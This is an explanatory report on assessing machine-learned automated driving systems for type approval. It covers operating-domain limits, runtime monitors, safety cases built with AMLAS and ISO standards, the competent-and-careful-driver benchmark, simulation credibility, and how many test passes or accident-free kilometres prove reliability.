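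The network may fail to detect a child in a carnival costume crossing the shuttle's loop if the training images contain nothing like the costume. This can happen well inside the domain, when the street is on the map, the light is good and the nearest road user is a pedestrian. Checking the seven conditions that the EU requires the system to recognise would not reveal the problem. But the manufacturer's safety analysis must also cover "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment" within the domain, and an assessor can use that clause to ask about the training data.

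Developers usually present a data coverage table. They label the training images with the attributes of the operating domain and count the images for each combination of attributes, such as light rain at dusk. They then measure the network's error rate for each combination on images kept out of training. If a combination has no images, they have to collect more data or narrow the domain.

A large number of images can come from very few situations. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 40,000 pictures of light rain in about 22 minutes, all from one shower and possibly one street. An assessor should therefore ask how many different days, places and people each count covers. The table also shows gaps only in attributes that someone thought of labelling. It would usually not show a lack of people in carnival costumes, for example, because few developers label them.

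WMG submitted a proposal for guidance on assessing AI datasets to GRVA in September 2025, according to the GlobalAutoRegs index. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover data handling, according to UNECE working documents. The system would rely on organisational processes rather than technical requirements. An audit of such processes can show that a company looks for gaps in its data, but it is much weaker evidence that the company has found them.

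### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Because no table of operating conditions is complete, some developers add a runtime monitor, a program that estimates during the drive how far the current input differs from the training data. The simplest kind raises an alarm if no class, such as pedestrian or car, gets a high enough probability from the network. Others compare the network's internal calculations with those for training images, or check whether several networks give different outputs. In each case the developers choose a threshold, for example one that accepts 95% of familiar images.

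These monitors work much better on obviously strange images than on subtly unfamiliar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, measures how often a monitor ranks an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. On a large set of everyday photographs, the best methods scored around 95% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar classes, but only around 80% when they were similar. The benchmark tests image classifiers, not vehicles, but the lower figure is probably the better guide for a shuttle, because a street with a costumed child in it looks mostly like any other street.

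A monitor that flags improbable inputs can unexpectedly miss unfamiliar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues used small photographs of animals and vehicles to train models to estimate how probable an image was. The models then rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023), Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the network's errors rather than by whether it detects unfamiliar inputs, because a network can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and make a mistake in a familiar one.

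False alarms are a serious practical limit. If the shuttle's monitor checks one image a second over a ten-hour day, it makes 36,000 checks. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would then produce up to 1,800 false alarms a day. To get down to one a day, the developers would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.003%, and at that setting the monitor would miss far more of the scenes it is meant to catch. They can require several alarms in a row before the shuttle responds, or have it slow down instead of stopping. A monitor with these compromises is still worth having, but an applicant should not use it to justify empty cells in the coverage table.

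### At the boundary

Vehicles ordinarily leave the domain, for example when rain gets heavier or street lamps fail. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the system must detect when a condition no longer holds and be able to anticipate exits. When it reaches the boundary, it warns the operator, if there is one, and carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. This ends in a minimal risk condition, in which the vehicle is stopped and stable. The vehicle should stop in the safest possible place and aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². It may move off again only after an operator or its self-checks confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

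For vehicles with standing passengers, the regulation sets a lower general limit of 2.4 m/s², though an emergency may justify braking harder. At that rate, the shuttle needs 6.4 metres to stop from 20 km/h. But if it has to reach a safe place and the nearest lay-by is 200 metres away, it drives for another 36 seconds in rain that is already above its limit. The network therefore has to work somewhat beyond the declared boundary, and the training data and tests have to cover those conditions too. Alternatively, the manufacturer can have the manoeuvre start at 2.0 millimetres an hour and keep the difference between that and the declared limit as a margin.

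A vehicle can also appear to have left its domain when it has not, for example because satellite positioning drifts. The European Commission's 2026 rules for valet parking allow the car to continue at once if the system confirms that it is still inside the domain.

If a person is available to drive, the system can hand over control. French traffic law requires it to request a handover when the conditions of use no longer hold, or when it predicts that they will probably lapse during the manoeuvre, according to the transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2022). The UN rules distinguish features that need a fallback user, who takes over on request, from features that do not. The system must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. If nobody responds, the vehicle goes into a "mitigated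 risk condition", the UN's term for the stopped state. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, published in July 2026, has a similar rule for level 3 systems, which must also be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, according to UNECE's documents.

A vehicle may leave its permitted operating conditions before a handover is complete. A car at 120 km/h covers 333 metres in ten seconds, so if its sensors detect a fog bank at 200 metres, a ten-second handover would end inside the fog. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the system should go straight to a mitigated risk condition when there is too little time for a handover. They also want the system to give up control gradually and, as soon as the handover begins, to switch off any films or games it had permitted. The United Kingdom has listed further open questions,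 including what a feature without a fallback user should record after it leaves its domain.

### Domains that are too broad or too narrow

A domain such as "public roads in normal weather" does not constrain the vehicle, because no observation would show that the vehicle had left it. An assessor can test for this problem by asking which sensor reading triggers an exit at each limit of the domain. The assessor can also check trial records. If a shuttle ran through a northern winter without one exit, it probably failed to detect the boundary of its domain. If the domain is broad but the data come from only two sunny cities, the coverage table will also have many empty cells.

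The operating conditions stated for valet parking now need closer scrutiny. The original EU rules confined it to "predefined parking facilities", but the March 2026 amendment replaced those words with a reference to the operational design domain. The operating manual must contain at least a process for assessing planned changes to the domain, such as a new ramp or a different layout.

Narrow domains are easier to defend but may be useless, because all the limits must be met at once. If each of the shuttle's eight attributes were within its limit 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be within limits only 0.95⁸ = 66% of the time. The shuttle would be out of service for about a third of the day, or would stop repeatedly in the road. The EU tests are meant to confirm that a vehicle does not block its lane with too many minimal risk manoeuvres. An assessor can estimate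 the number of stops in advance by comparing the limits with local weather records and traffic counts.

Some exclusions are unacceptable even if they would rarely stop the vehicle. It is reasonable to exclude snow, because the operator can leave the shuttle in the garage when snow is forecast, but not small children or cyclists without lights, who appear with little warning when the shuttle is already on the road. Excluding them would remove some of the hardest scenarios from the tests, although the shuttle would still encounter these people in service. For each exclusion, the assessor should ask whether the vehicle could detect the condition and stop safely before anyone was in danger.

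## Building and judging the safety case

Once the manufacturer has defined the operating domain, it has to convince the authority that the system is safe throughout it. No affordable number of track tests can show that for a learned component. Under Regulation 185, the authority therefore audits how the manufacturer manages safety, then examines the manufacturer's argument that the driving system is safe enough.

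### The company first, then the system

A safety management system (SMS) is a company's set of processes for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking later whether the decision worked. UN News (2026) reports that it has to cover the driving system's full life cycle. Suppose that during trials of the 20 km/h town shuttle, a safety driver reports that it braked late for a man on crutches. An auditor will want to know who received the report, who had the power to stop the trials, and whether anyone searched the training data for other people on crutches. The auditor should ask for records of real reports, because a flow chart of the process doesn't show whether anyone follows it.

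The audit also covers the company's safety policy. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this includes the principles behind the SMS, the company's recognition of the risks in its work, the structure for making safety decisions, and how the company engages staff in a safety culture. None of this is specific to machine learning. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that the UN group on AI add organisational risks to its risk catalogue, including safety processes that degrade over time and a lack of independence between development and verification. Independence matters a good deal here because a team that trains a network and also picks its test images can easily, without meaning to, choose images that the network handles well.

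A well-run company can still build a bad detector, so the manufacturer also needs a safety case for the system itself. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated use and setting. A claim might be that the shuttle stops for anyone on the zebra crossings along its route, and the evidence might be 400 successful runs on a test track. The argument is the reasoning that links the runs to the claim, for instance that the track has every crossing layout on the route and the dummies look enough like people to the sensors. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, in which each claim divides into narrower ones until every branch ends in evidence.

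Assessors should spend much of their time on the argument, since 400 successful test runs prove little if every dummy wore a bright jacket. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), companies could make their case for driver assistance by collecting the documents that the standards call for, but this is insufficient for automated driving. The paper proposes that developers build the argument alongside the design. This is sensible because a gap in the argument is much cheaper to close before the company has collected its training data.

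The manufacturer's top-level claim in the safety case is that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The authority reviews the case and can run its own tests to confirm parts of it. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations and other test environments are credible.

### A competent and careful driver

Under Regulation 185, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", as quoted in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a UK Department for Transport consultation on safety principles. The regulation describes this as a general concept and does not quantify it.

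A competent and careful driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is hard to say how much safer, because police crash records do not reliably separate careful drivers from careless ones, so there is no official crash rate for careful drivers. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, which found an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. That is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than ordinary drivers, but it does not show how they compare with careful ones.

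The draft guidance on Regulation 185 lets the manufacturer choose how to determine what a competent and careful driver would achieve. The manufacturer explains its method and how it applies the concept, taking account of national differences. It may use a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours, or both. The United Kingdom proposed the underlying text in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the experts revised it in July. Under the proposed wording, no approach is presumed better than another, as GlobalAutoRegs notes, and data on human drivers need to be selected and interpreted appropriately.

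A reference driver is a simple mathematical model of a human driver. Regulation 157 already contains one for motorway traffic. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then builds up to a deceleration of 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the car travels 19 metres before the brakes come on. The automated system must avoid the collisions that this driver would avoid.

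The behavioural approach is closer to a driving test. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch authority RDW is considering it for automated lane keeping. Under this approach, a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. In the United Kingdom, the driving test agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted the examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. People seem to find this approach natural. Participants in the department's public workshops described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than statistics.

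This freedom makes approved systems hard to compare. Suppose one robotaxi company simulates 10,000 cut-ins and shows that its system avoids every collision the reference driver would avoid. A competitor has examiners ride in its cars for 100 hours and grade their driving. The cut-in simulations don't test whether the first company's cars pass too close to cyclists, and the competitor's cars may not meet a single emergency in 100 hours. Both companies could win approval, but nobody could tell from their safety cases whose cars are safer. Each company also has a reason to choose the method on which its system does best.

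Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. One alternative is a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport considered and rejected such a target for its own principles. Early fleets are too small to produce statistically significant results, collision rates differ between types of road, and police data are unreliable in some areas. Collision figures also become available too late, because the authority has to decide before the cars are in service.

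These are good reasons not to rely on a collision target for the first approvals, but manufacturers could still report a few common measures alongside their own method. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of candidate measures on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Neither measure captures everything a careful driver does, but both would at least let an authority compare two robotaxis in the same city.

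### What the standards add

Regulation 185 requires an SMS and a safety case, and the EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles impose similar duties. The technical standards below are voluntary, but they give manufacturers an accepted way to produce parts of the case.

| Document | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A method for hazards from faulty electronics and software | Hazards that arise when nothing is broken |
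| ISO 21448:2022 | A method for hazards from insufficient performance (SOTIF) | Deliberate attacks; detailed rules for training data |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Safety requirements, data, training and testing for AI components | Pass marks; the vehicle's driving behaviour as a whole |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Design, testing and post-sale safety for complete level 3 and 4 systems | Driver assistance; systems already under development when it appeared |
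| UL 4600 | Topics that a safety case for an autonomous product has to address | Pass marks; prescribed tests |
| AMLAS | A step-by-step argument for one machine-learned component | Proof that the component received the right requirements |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could prevent the harm. A worse rating requires stricter development methods. The standard suits a steering motor or a warning lamp, but it gives little help with a network that runs without malfunction but fails to detect a pedestrian. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) explains that MISRA's 2019 guidelines covered only that functional-safety argument. The 2024 document sets out claims for automated transport as a service, from development through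 manufacture and operation to decommissioning.

ISO 21448 covers hazards such as a pedestrian the system fails to detect. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard's process. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, and change the system if the resulting risk is too high. They then test the scenarios they know to be dangerous and search for unknown ones. If they find that a child in a carnival costume is a dangerous scenario, for example, they add it to the known scenarios. The process ends when the estimated risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is small enough, and this estimate is the weakest part of the method. Borg and colleagues add that each organisation still has to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

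ISO/PAS 8800 deals most directly with training data and network errors. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group on AI used it as a main reference for its catalogue of 23 risks. But an AI component can meet all its requirements and still contribute to bad driving if those requirements are wrong, so the manufacturer also needs a safety argument for the complete vehicle. ISO/TS 5083 provides guidance for this, but its scope, published by BSI, exempts driving systems that were already in operation or under development when it appeared. Since large driving systems take years to develop, many of the first applicants under Regulation 185 could probably claim the exemption.

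UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, concentrates on the safety case. It lists subjects and common mistakes that a safety case should address, and it calls for independent assessment. The list is useful for finding omissions, but it doesn't ensure that each subject is addressed well.

A company could in theory obtain approval without following any of these standards, but it would have to explain why its own methods are as good. Car makers also usually require ISO 26262 in their suppliers' contracts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed introduction to the UN guidance states that its examples are not compulsory and that an authority must assess each safety case on its own merits.

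### One branch for a pedestrian detector

The town shuttle uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. One hazard is that it drives into someone on a zebra crossing because the network failed to detect them. AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York, describes how to get from a hazard like this to evidence about the network.

The engineers begin with the shuttle's stopping distance. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second. Braking gently enough for standing passengers, it needs 6.4 metres to stop. If the software and brakes take half a second to respond, they add 2.8 metres, and the manufacturer wants the shuttle to stop 2 metres before the crossing. The total is 11.2 metres, which the engineers round up to 12. The detector therefore has to report anyone on the crossing, or about to step onto it, by the time the shuttle is 12 metres away.

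A person may emerge from behind a parked van when the shuttle is only 14 metres from the crossing. The network must then detect the person within the next 2 metres, which the shuttle covers in just over a third of a second. At 30 images a second, the network gets about ten images.

The engineers now have to restate "report the person" as a requirement on the network's output. Hawkins and colleagues give an example for a car 50 metres from a crossing. The network draws a box around each pedestrian in the image, and the box may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole person. This requirement is useful for locating people, but a network that draws no boxes would satisfy it, so the shuttle also needs a limit on missed people.

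Suppose the risk analysis allows the shuttle to miss one pedestrian in 100,000 at crossings. The shuttle also has a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and conventional software stops the shuttle if the lidar detects a large object ahead. If this backup catches 99% of the people whom the network misses, the network may miss one person in 1,000, because 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000. AMLAS allows the requirement on the network to be relaxed in this way when another component provides a backup. But the 99% has to come from tests with people whom the network missed. A person in a dark, wet coat can be hard for both sensors to detect, so the lidar's success rate with pedestrians in general would overstate how many of the missed people it catches.

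If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a child one metre tall at 14 metres appears 1,000 × 1/14, or about 71, pixels high. The training data must therefore include plenty of people at that size, in all the light and rain conditions the manufacturer has declared. It must also include people partly hidden by vehicles and people on crutches or in wheelchairs.

| Step | Content for the shuttle | Evidence |
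|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The shuttle hits someone on a crossing | Hazard analysis, accident records |
| Vehicle requirement | Stop 2 m before an occupied crossing | Braking measurements on wet and dry roads |
| Detector requirement | Report the person by 12 m; miss at most 1 person in 1,000 | Distance calculation, tests of the lidar backup |
| Data requirement | Small, partly hidden and unusual pedestrians in all declared conditions | Coverage table, second check of the labels |
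| Network result | Limit met on images that played no part in training | Results counted by person, from streets not used for training |
| Vehicle result | The shuttle stops | Runs with the final cameras, computer and brakes |

The vehicle runs are necessary even if the network passes every image test, because the shuttle's computer may process images more slowly than the laboratory's. Another half second of delay would use up the 2-metre margin and put the shuttle on the crossing.

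This branch also depends on the requirements passed to the component being correct. Hawkins and colleagues treat this as an assumption that the manufacturer has to justify elsewhere in the safety case. If the half-second response time is wrong, the shuttle could stop too late even if the evidence about the network is flawless.

A real safety case takes far more work than the table suggests. Borg and colleagues published a complete one for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulator. Although they deliberately chose a minimal operating domain, they still needed 34 separate pieces of documentation and evidence to follow the AMLAS process. They found simulated training images particularly limited as examples of scenes without pedestrians. A simulator contains only what someone has modelled, so it leaves out many of the things on a real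 street that a network might mistake for a person.

The other lesson concerns how developers choose between trained networks. They combine several scores in a formula that determines, for example, how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one missed pedestrian. Choosing the formula is a safety decision, even though it may look like routine tuning. An assessor should ask who chose it and whether the safety team agreed.

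The branch works because the shuttle has a separate detector whose output an assessor can check. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers large models that turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into driving actions. It extends the usual hazard analysis to those instructions, since a passenger could ask the car to do something dangerous. It also offers reusable argument structures and applies them to a reference system called SimLingo. This shows that developers can write such a case, but not that an authority would find it convincing.

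### Ten images of the same person

The table counts results by person because counting by image can produce absurdly good figures. Suppose the network detects a visible pedestrian in 95% of images. It has ten images, and one detection is enough to make the shuttle brake. If each image were an independent chance, the probability of missing the person in all ten would be

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001

or about one in 10 trillion. The network would appear to meet its limit of one in 1,000 with ten billion times to spare.

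But the ten images show the same person in the same coat and the same light, a fraction of a second apart. If the network fails on one of them, it will probably fail on the next. Suppose it misses a particular 1% of pedestrians in every image and detects the other 99% in 96% of images. Its average detection rate is still 0.99 × 0.96 = 95%, so a test that counts images gives the same result as before. The shuttle would fail to detect at least one person in 100, which is ten times the permitted rate and about 100 billion times the first estimate.

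A faster camera would make the mistake worse. With 20 images instead of ten, assuming that the images are independent gives a miss rate of about one in 100 trillion trillion, while the true rate is still at least 1%.

An assessor can check for this by counting the people the network never detected. In a test with 1,000 different pedestrians, independent errors would leave essentially no one undetected, but if the network always misses 1% of people, about ten would go undetected. Even one such case is enough to reject the independence claim. The manufacturer should then find out what the missed people have in common, because this may point to a gap in the training data.

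Anyone who multiplies small probabilities in a safety case may be wrongly assuming that the failures are independent. Two cameras that use the same network are not independent, and neither are two networks trained on the same images. When a safety case contains a very small probability, the assessor should check whether it came from multiplication and, if so, ask for evidence that the failures are unrelated.

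### Cases that argue for approval

The people who write a safety case want the authority to approve the system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. Developers of a learned component can do this in good faith in many ways. For example, if the component fails to detect a child in a test image, a developer can decide that the image was mislabelled and delete it, or can dismiss a bad result at dusk as an outlier.

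A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a poor safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record. They did not recognise how serious the fire hazard was.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that a written argument gives critics something to challenge, whereas a test certificate shows only that the product passed. This is a fair answer if someone does challenge the argument. The manufacturer could give that job to a separate team, and the authority could ask for the best evidence against each major claim and for every failed test with its explanation, including the images that developers removed. If the safety case for a neural network contains no unfavourable evidence, an assessor should be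 suspicious.

Another objection is that documentation can take the place of engineering. If SMIRK needed 34 documents and other pieces of evidence for one component in a simulator, a robotaxi will need far more, and engineers who are writing them are not improving the detector. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise", in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The warning applies mainly to the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 requires an authority to review the case, but the review helps only if the assessors understand machine learning.

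Even so, Consumer Reports supports requiring both an SMS and a safety case, because the company then has to keep its claims valid as the software changes. It also wants vehicles to keep meeting the ordinary safety standards, so that a company cannot use a persuasive safety case to excuse a failed requirement. This seems the right combination, because fixed tests leave little room for argument and the safety case covers the many situations for which nobody has written a test.

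Some recent drafting on the SMS moves in the wrong direction. In July 2026 experts considered removing an expectation that companies develop and maintain staff competence through structured training. The replacement text focuses on whether companies have and maintain training plans, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A similar proposal replaced a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about whether such channels exist. Auditors will find the new wording easier to apply consistently, but a company can have a training plan even if its staff are untrained.

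Authorities also lack an agreed way to decide when a safety case is good enough. Borg and colleagues cite earlier researchers who left open how to decide whether a case has dealt sufficiently with a particular concern about a neural network, and who warned against inferring safety from accuracy scores. Two competent assessors could study the same branch of the shuttle's safety case and disagree about whether the data include enough people on crutches.

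The United Kingdom found mismatches between the regulation's requirements and its assessment provisions, which add to the uncertainty. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British paper of 30 September 2026 compares the requirements in sections 6 and 7 with the assessment provisions in section 8, and also points out differences in wording. If a requirement has no assessment provision, one authority may examine it closely and another may accept a short statement, yet other countries that apply the regulation have to recognise both approvals. If an assessment provision has no matching requirement, an authority may assess something that the manufacturer never had a clear duty to provide.

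The British paper lists five options for section 8: keep it as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into other sections or remove it. Aligning it would take the most work, but removing it would leave each authority to devise its own checks. In the meantime, authorities can compare their interpretations in a UN workshop on implementation, which first met on 15 October 2026 under Canadian, French and Japanese chairs.

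## Testing, and what the results can prove

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. The UN's new rules for automated driving call for all three, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A simulator can run thousands of near-collisions overnight. Track tests use real cameras and brakes, but with dummies in place of people. Tests on public roads involve real people, but emergencies there are rare.

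### Who runs which tests

The manufacturer runs most of the tests. Under the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, it submits the results to the approval authority, which checks that they cover the operating domain and confirms a sample of them. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that the authority agrees on the test parameters with the manufacturer and selects the tests that it or its technical service will conduct or witness.

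The authority assesses simulations mostly by examining documents. It must accept the simulator as credible before the manufacturer relies on it, but it does not have to run simulations itself. The manufacturer cannot get approval with simulations alone or use them to replace the required physical tests.

The European Commission's minimum list of track tests includes a dummy pedestrian that crosses at 5 km/h, a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h, a dustbin or fallen bicycle in the lane, and a car ahead that swerves to reveal a stationary motorcycle. Another test checks that the vehicle does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole lid or a small branch. This test is useful because developers can make a network miss fewer pedestrians by making it report objects more readily, which also causes more false alarms.

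The rules also define how late another vehicle may cut in before a collision becomes excusable. The automated vehicle must avoid the collision if the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

where *v* is the closing speed, *β* the automated vehicle's maximum deceleration, *ρ* the delay before it starts braking and *τ* the time its brakes take to reach that deceleration. For the town shuttle with standing passengers, the last three values are 2.4 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.12 seconds. If a car doing 10 km/h pulls in front of the shuttle at 20 km/h, the closing speed is 2.8 m/s and the limit is 0.74 seconds, or a gap of about 2 metres. Testers have to try cut-ins on both sides of the limit.

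The public-road tests cover junctions, roundabouts, roadworks, police signals and parking. They show whether the vehicle obeys traffic rules and fits in with other traffic. Testers cannot stage a near-collision among real pedestrians, so a smooth drive through town is weak evidence of how the vehicle would handle an emergency.

It is not entirely clear how much of the testing the authority must see for itself. Under the regulation, the authority "shall conduct or shall witness at least the following tests". Ciuffo and colleagues read this more loosely, as letting the authority choose which tests to attend. The regulation prevails if the two conflict. On the looser reading, one authority could watch nearly every test and another only a few, and both certificates would be valid throughout the EU.

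The UN texts also provide for confirmatory tests during the assessment, and UNECE drafted guidance on these tests in May 2026. Even driver assistance now involves evidence from both physical tests and simulations. The contents list of Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes an annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of simulations.

### Showing that a simulation is credible

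Under the EU rules, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must give the authority a "simulation handbook". It describes what the simulator can do, what it leaves out, which data the engineers used to build it and which version produced each result. If the simulator uses random numbers, the engineers must be able to rerun a test exactly. The manufacturer must also show that the people who operate the simulator understand its limits.

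The technical core of the handbook is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. For example, engineers can see whether the simulated shuttle stops in the 6.4 metres they calculated by hand. Validation checks that the equations describe the real vehicle. The engineers brake the real shuttle on a wet track, say 30 times, and compare the stopping distances with the simulated ones.

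They then vary inputs such as tyre grip to find out which affect the result most, and estimate how uncertain the result is. If the simulated stopping distance could be wrong by half a metre, the manufacturer may have to add a safety margin, in which case a shuttle that stops 30 centimetres from a simulated pedestrian would not pass.

The rules do not set a general figure for how closely simulation and reality must match. The manufacturer chooses a tolerance and justifies it. Some freedom is necessary, because an error of half a metre matters at a zebra crossing but hardly at all when the vehicle is choosing a motorway lane. But the authority then needs someone who can recognise when a tolerance is too generous.

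The UN texts take a similar approach. Two weeks before the June 2026 vote, GlobalAutoRegs recorded a proposal that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. GRVA submitted guidance for assessors, GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document*, to WP.29's November session. The guidance also covers test environments.

### Simulated camera images

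Planning software that works from a list of objects is fairly easy to test in simulation. If the list contains a pedestrian 14 metres ahead walking at 5 km/h, the software responds the same way whether the entry came from a real street or a simulated one. A neural network that processes camera images is harder to test this way, because simulated pixels differ from real ones in sensor noise, motion blur and reflections on wet asphalt. A simulated image can look realistic to an engineer and still differ from a real one in a detail that changes the network's output.

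Simulated tests can understate or overstate how well a network detects pedestrians. The network may miss simulated pedestrians because they look unlike the people in its training data, and the developers then spend weeks on a fault that would never occur on a real road. It is more dangerous if simulated pedestrians are too easy to detect, perhaps because they have clean outlines or because the simulator contains only a few dozen figures. If the developers also trained the network on images from the same simulator, a good score may mean only that the network has learned those figures.

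A simulation can match the average result of real tests and still miss failures. The shuttle's detector has to report a person while they are still at least 12 metres away. Suppose that in real track runs it first reports the dummy at distances between 9 and 27 metres, with an average of 18. In simulated copies of the same runs, the distances lie between 17 and 19 metres, also with an average of 18. The simulation shows none of the late reports that occur on the track.

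A better check is to run the same detector on real and simulated versions of the same scene. *Homologation tests protocols & strategy*, by Regnier, Piperno and colleagues, describes a plan to do this for fog as part of PRISSMA, a 2021–2024 French research project on approving AI-based vehicles. Cerema, a French public institute, has a chamber that produces artificial fog and rain. Its staff planned to film 100 pedestrians there by day and by night, in clear air, in fog with 23 metres of visibility and in fog with 10 metres. Filming each pedestrian twice in each condition would produce 1,200 videos. The researchers would then add digital fog to the clear videos and compare the detector's scores on the chamber fog and the digital fog.

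This is a good design because the pedestrians stay the same and only the fog changes. But the results should be compared person by person. If the detector found 90 of the 100 people in each kind of fog, the scores would be equal, but it could have missed a different ten people each time. Even perfect agreement would validate the digital fog only for that detector and that camera.

Standards will be of limited help here. ISO is close to publishing a standard on virtual test environments, but it does not cover the validation of individual models, such as sensor models. An assessor could therefore have a simulator that meets the standard and still not know whether its camera images are good enough.

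Developers can avoid artificial images by replaying recordings from real drives, but a recording cannot respond to the vehicle. If the new software brakes earlier than the recording car did, the next image still shows the street from where the recording car was. Developers can also drive a real vehicle on an empty track and add virtual traffic by computer. The braking and steering are then real, but developers still have to generate the sensor data for the virtual cars. With an end-to-end system, they can't supply a list of objects instead.

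Retraining the network also affects the validity of the simulator. The new version may react to image details that the old one ignored, so the previous comparison of real and simulated images may no longer hold. The EU rules let manufacturers carry over results from earlier credibility assessments. That is sensible for a model of the brakes, but for camera images an assessor should ask the manufacturer to repeat at least part of the comparison.

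### How much a pass on the track proves

The EU's list of track tests does not specify how many times each test must be repeated. This would matter little for brakes, but it matters for a learned detector, which may pass one run and fail the next.

Suppose the shuttle stops for the dummy in 95% of runs. It would still pass all three test runs 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86), even though failing to stop for one pedestrian in 20 would be terrible at a zebra crossing.

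To find out how many passes are enough, the assessor can calculate how easily a poor system would achieve them by luck. A system that passes a fraction *r* of runs will pass *n* independent runs with probability *r*ⁿ. To show 99% reliability with 95% confidence, *n* must be so large that a system with exactly 99% reliability would pass every run at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

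The shuttle therefore needs 299 consecutive passes. If it fails once, it needs 473 runs in total. Shorter series prove surprisingly little:

| Consecutive passes | Reliability shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

At ten minutes a run, 299 runs take 50 hours. Repeating them for each of the shuttle's 32 pairwise scenes would take 66 days of non-stop driving. The shuttle's detector is required to miss no more than one person in 1,000, and showing that it meets this limit would take the number of trials in the last row of the table. Developers can run that many trials on stored images of different people, but hardly with a whole vehicle and a dummy.

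If the testers run the same dummy in the same light 299 times, they learn mainly about those conditions. If they draw 299 different situations at random from the operating domain, the 99% applies to the domain as a whole, which is usually more useful. But a shuttle that always fails for people on crutches would still have a 22% chance of passing all 299 runs if such people appeared in 0.5% of the situations in the domain. The testers therefore need to include people from rare groups deliberately, as well as drawing situations at random.

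Testers learn more from each run if they record measurements and not just pass or fail. Ten stops that all end about 2 metres from the dummy are much more reassuring than ten that end anywhere between 10 centimetres and 4 metres. But consistent measurements don't rule out a sudden failure, because a network may detect the dummy early in ten runs and not at all in the eleventh.

### Kilometres without a death

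Deaths are rare even with human drivers, which makes it hard to assess safety by counting deaths in public-road driving, although this seems a more direct test. Regnier and colleagues put the rate in OECD countries at around five deaths per billion kilometres, but cite no source.

Suppose a fleet drives *n* kilometres without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate *λ* per kilometre, the probability of having none is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

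e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, a fleet must drive 3 / 0.000000005 = 600 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below five deaths per billion kilometres. This treats each fatal crash as one death. A hundred test cars that each cover 300 kilometres a day would need about 55 years to drive that far.

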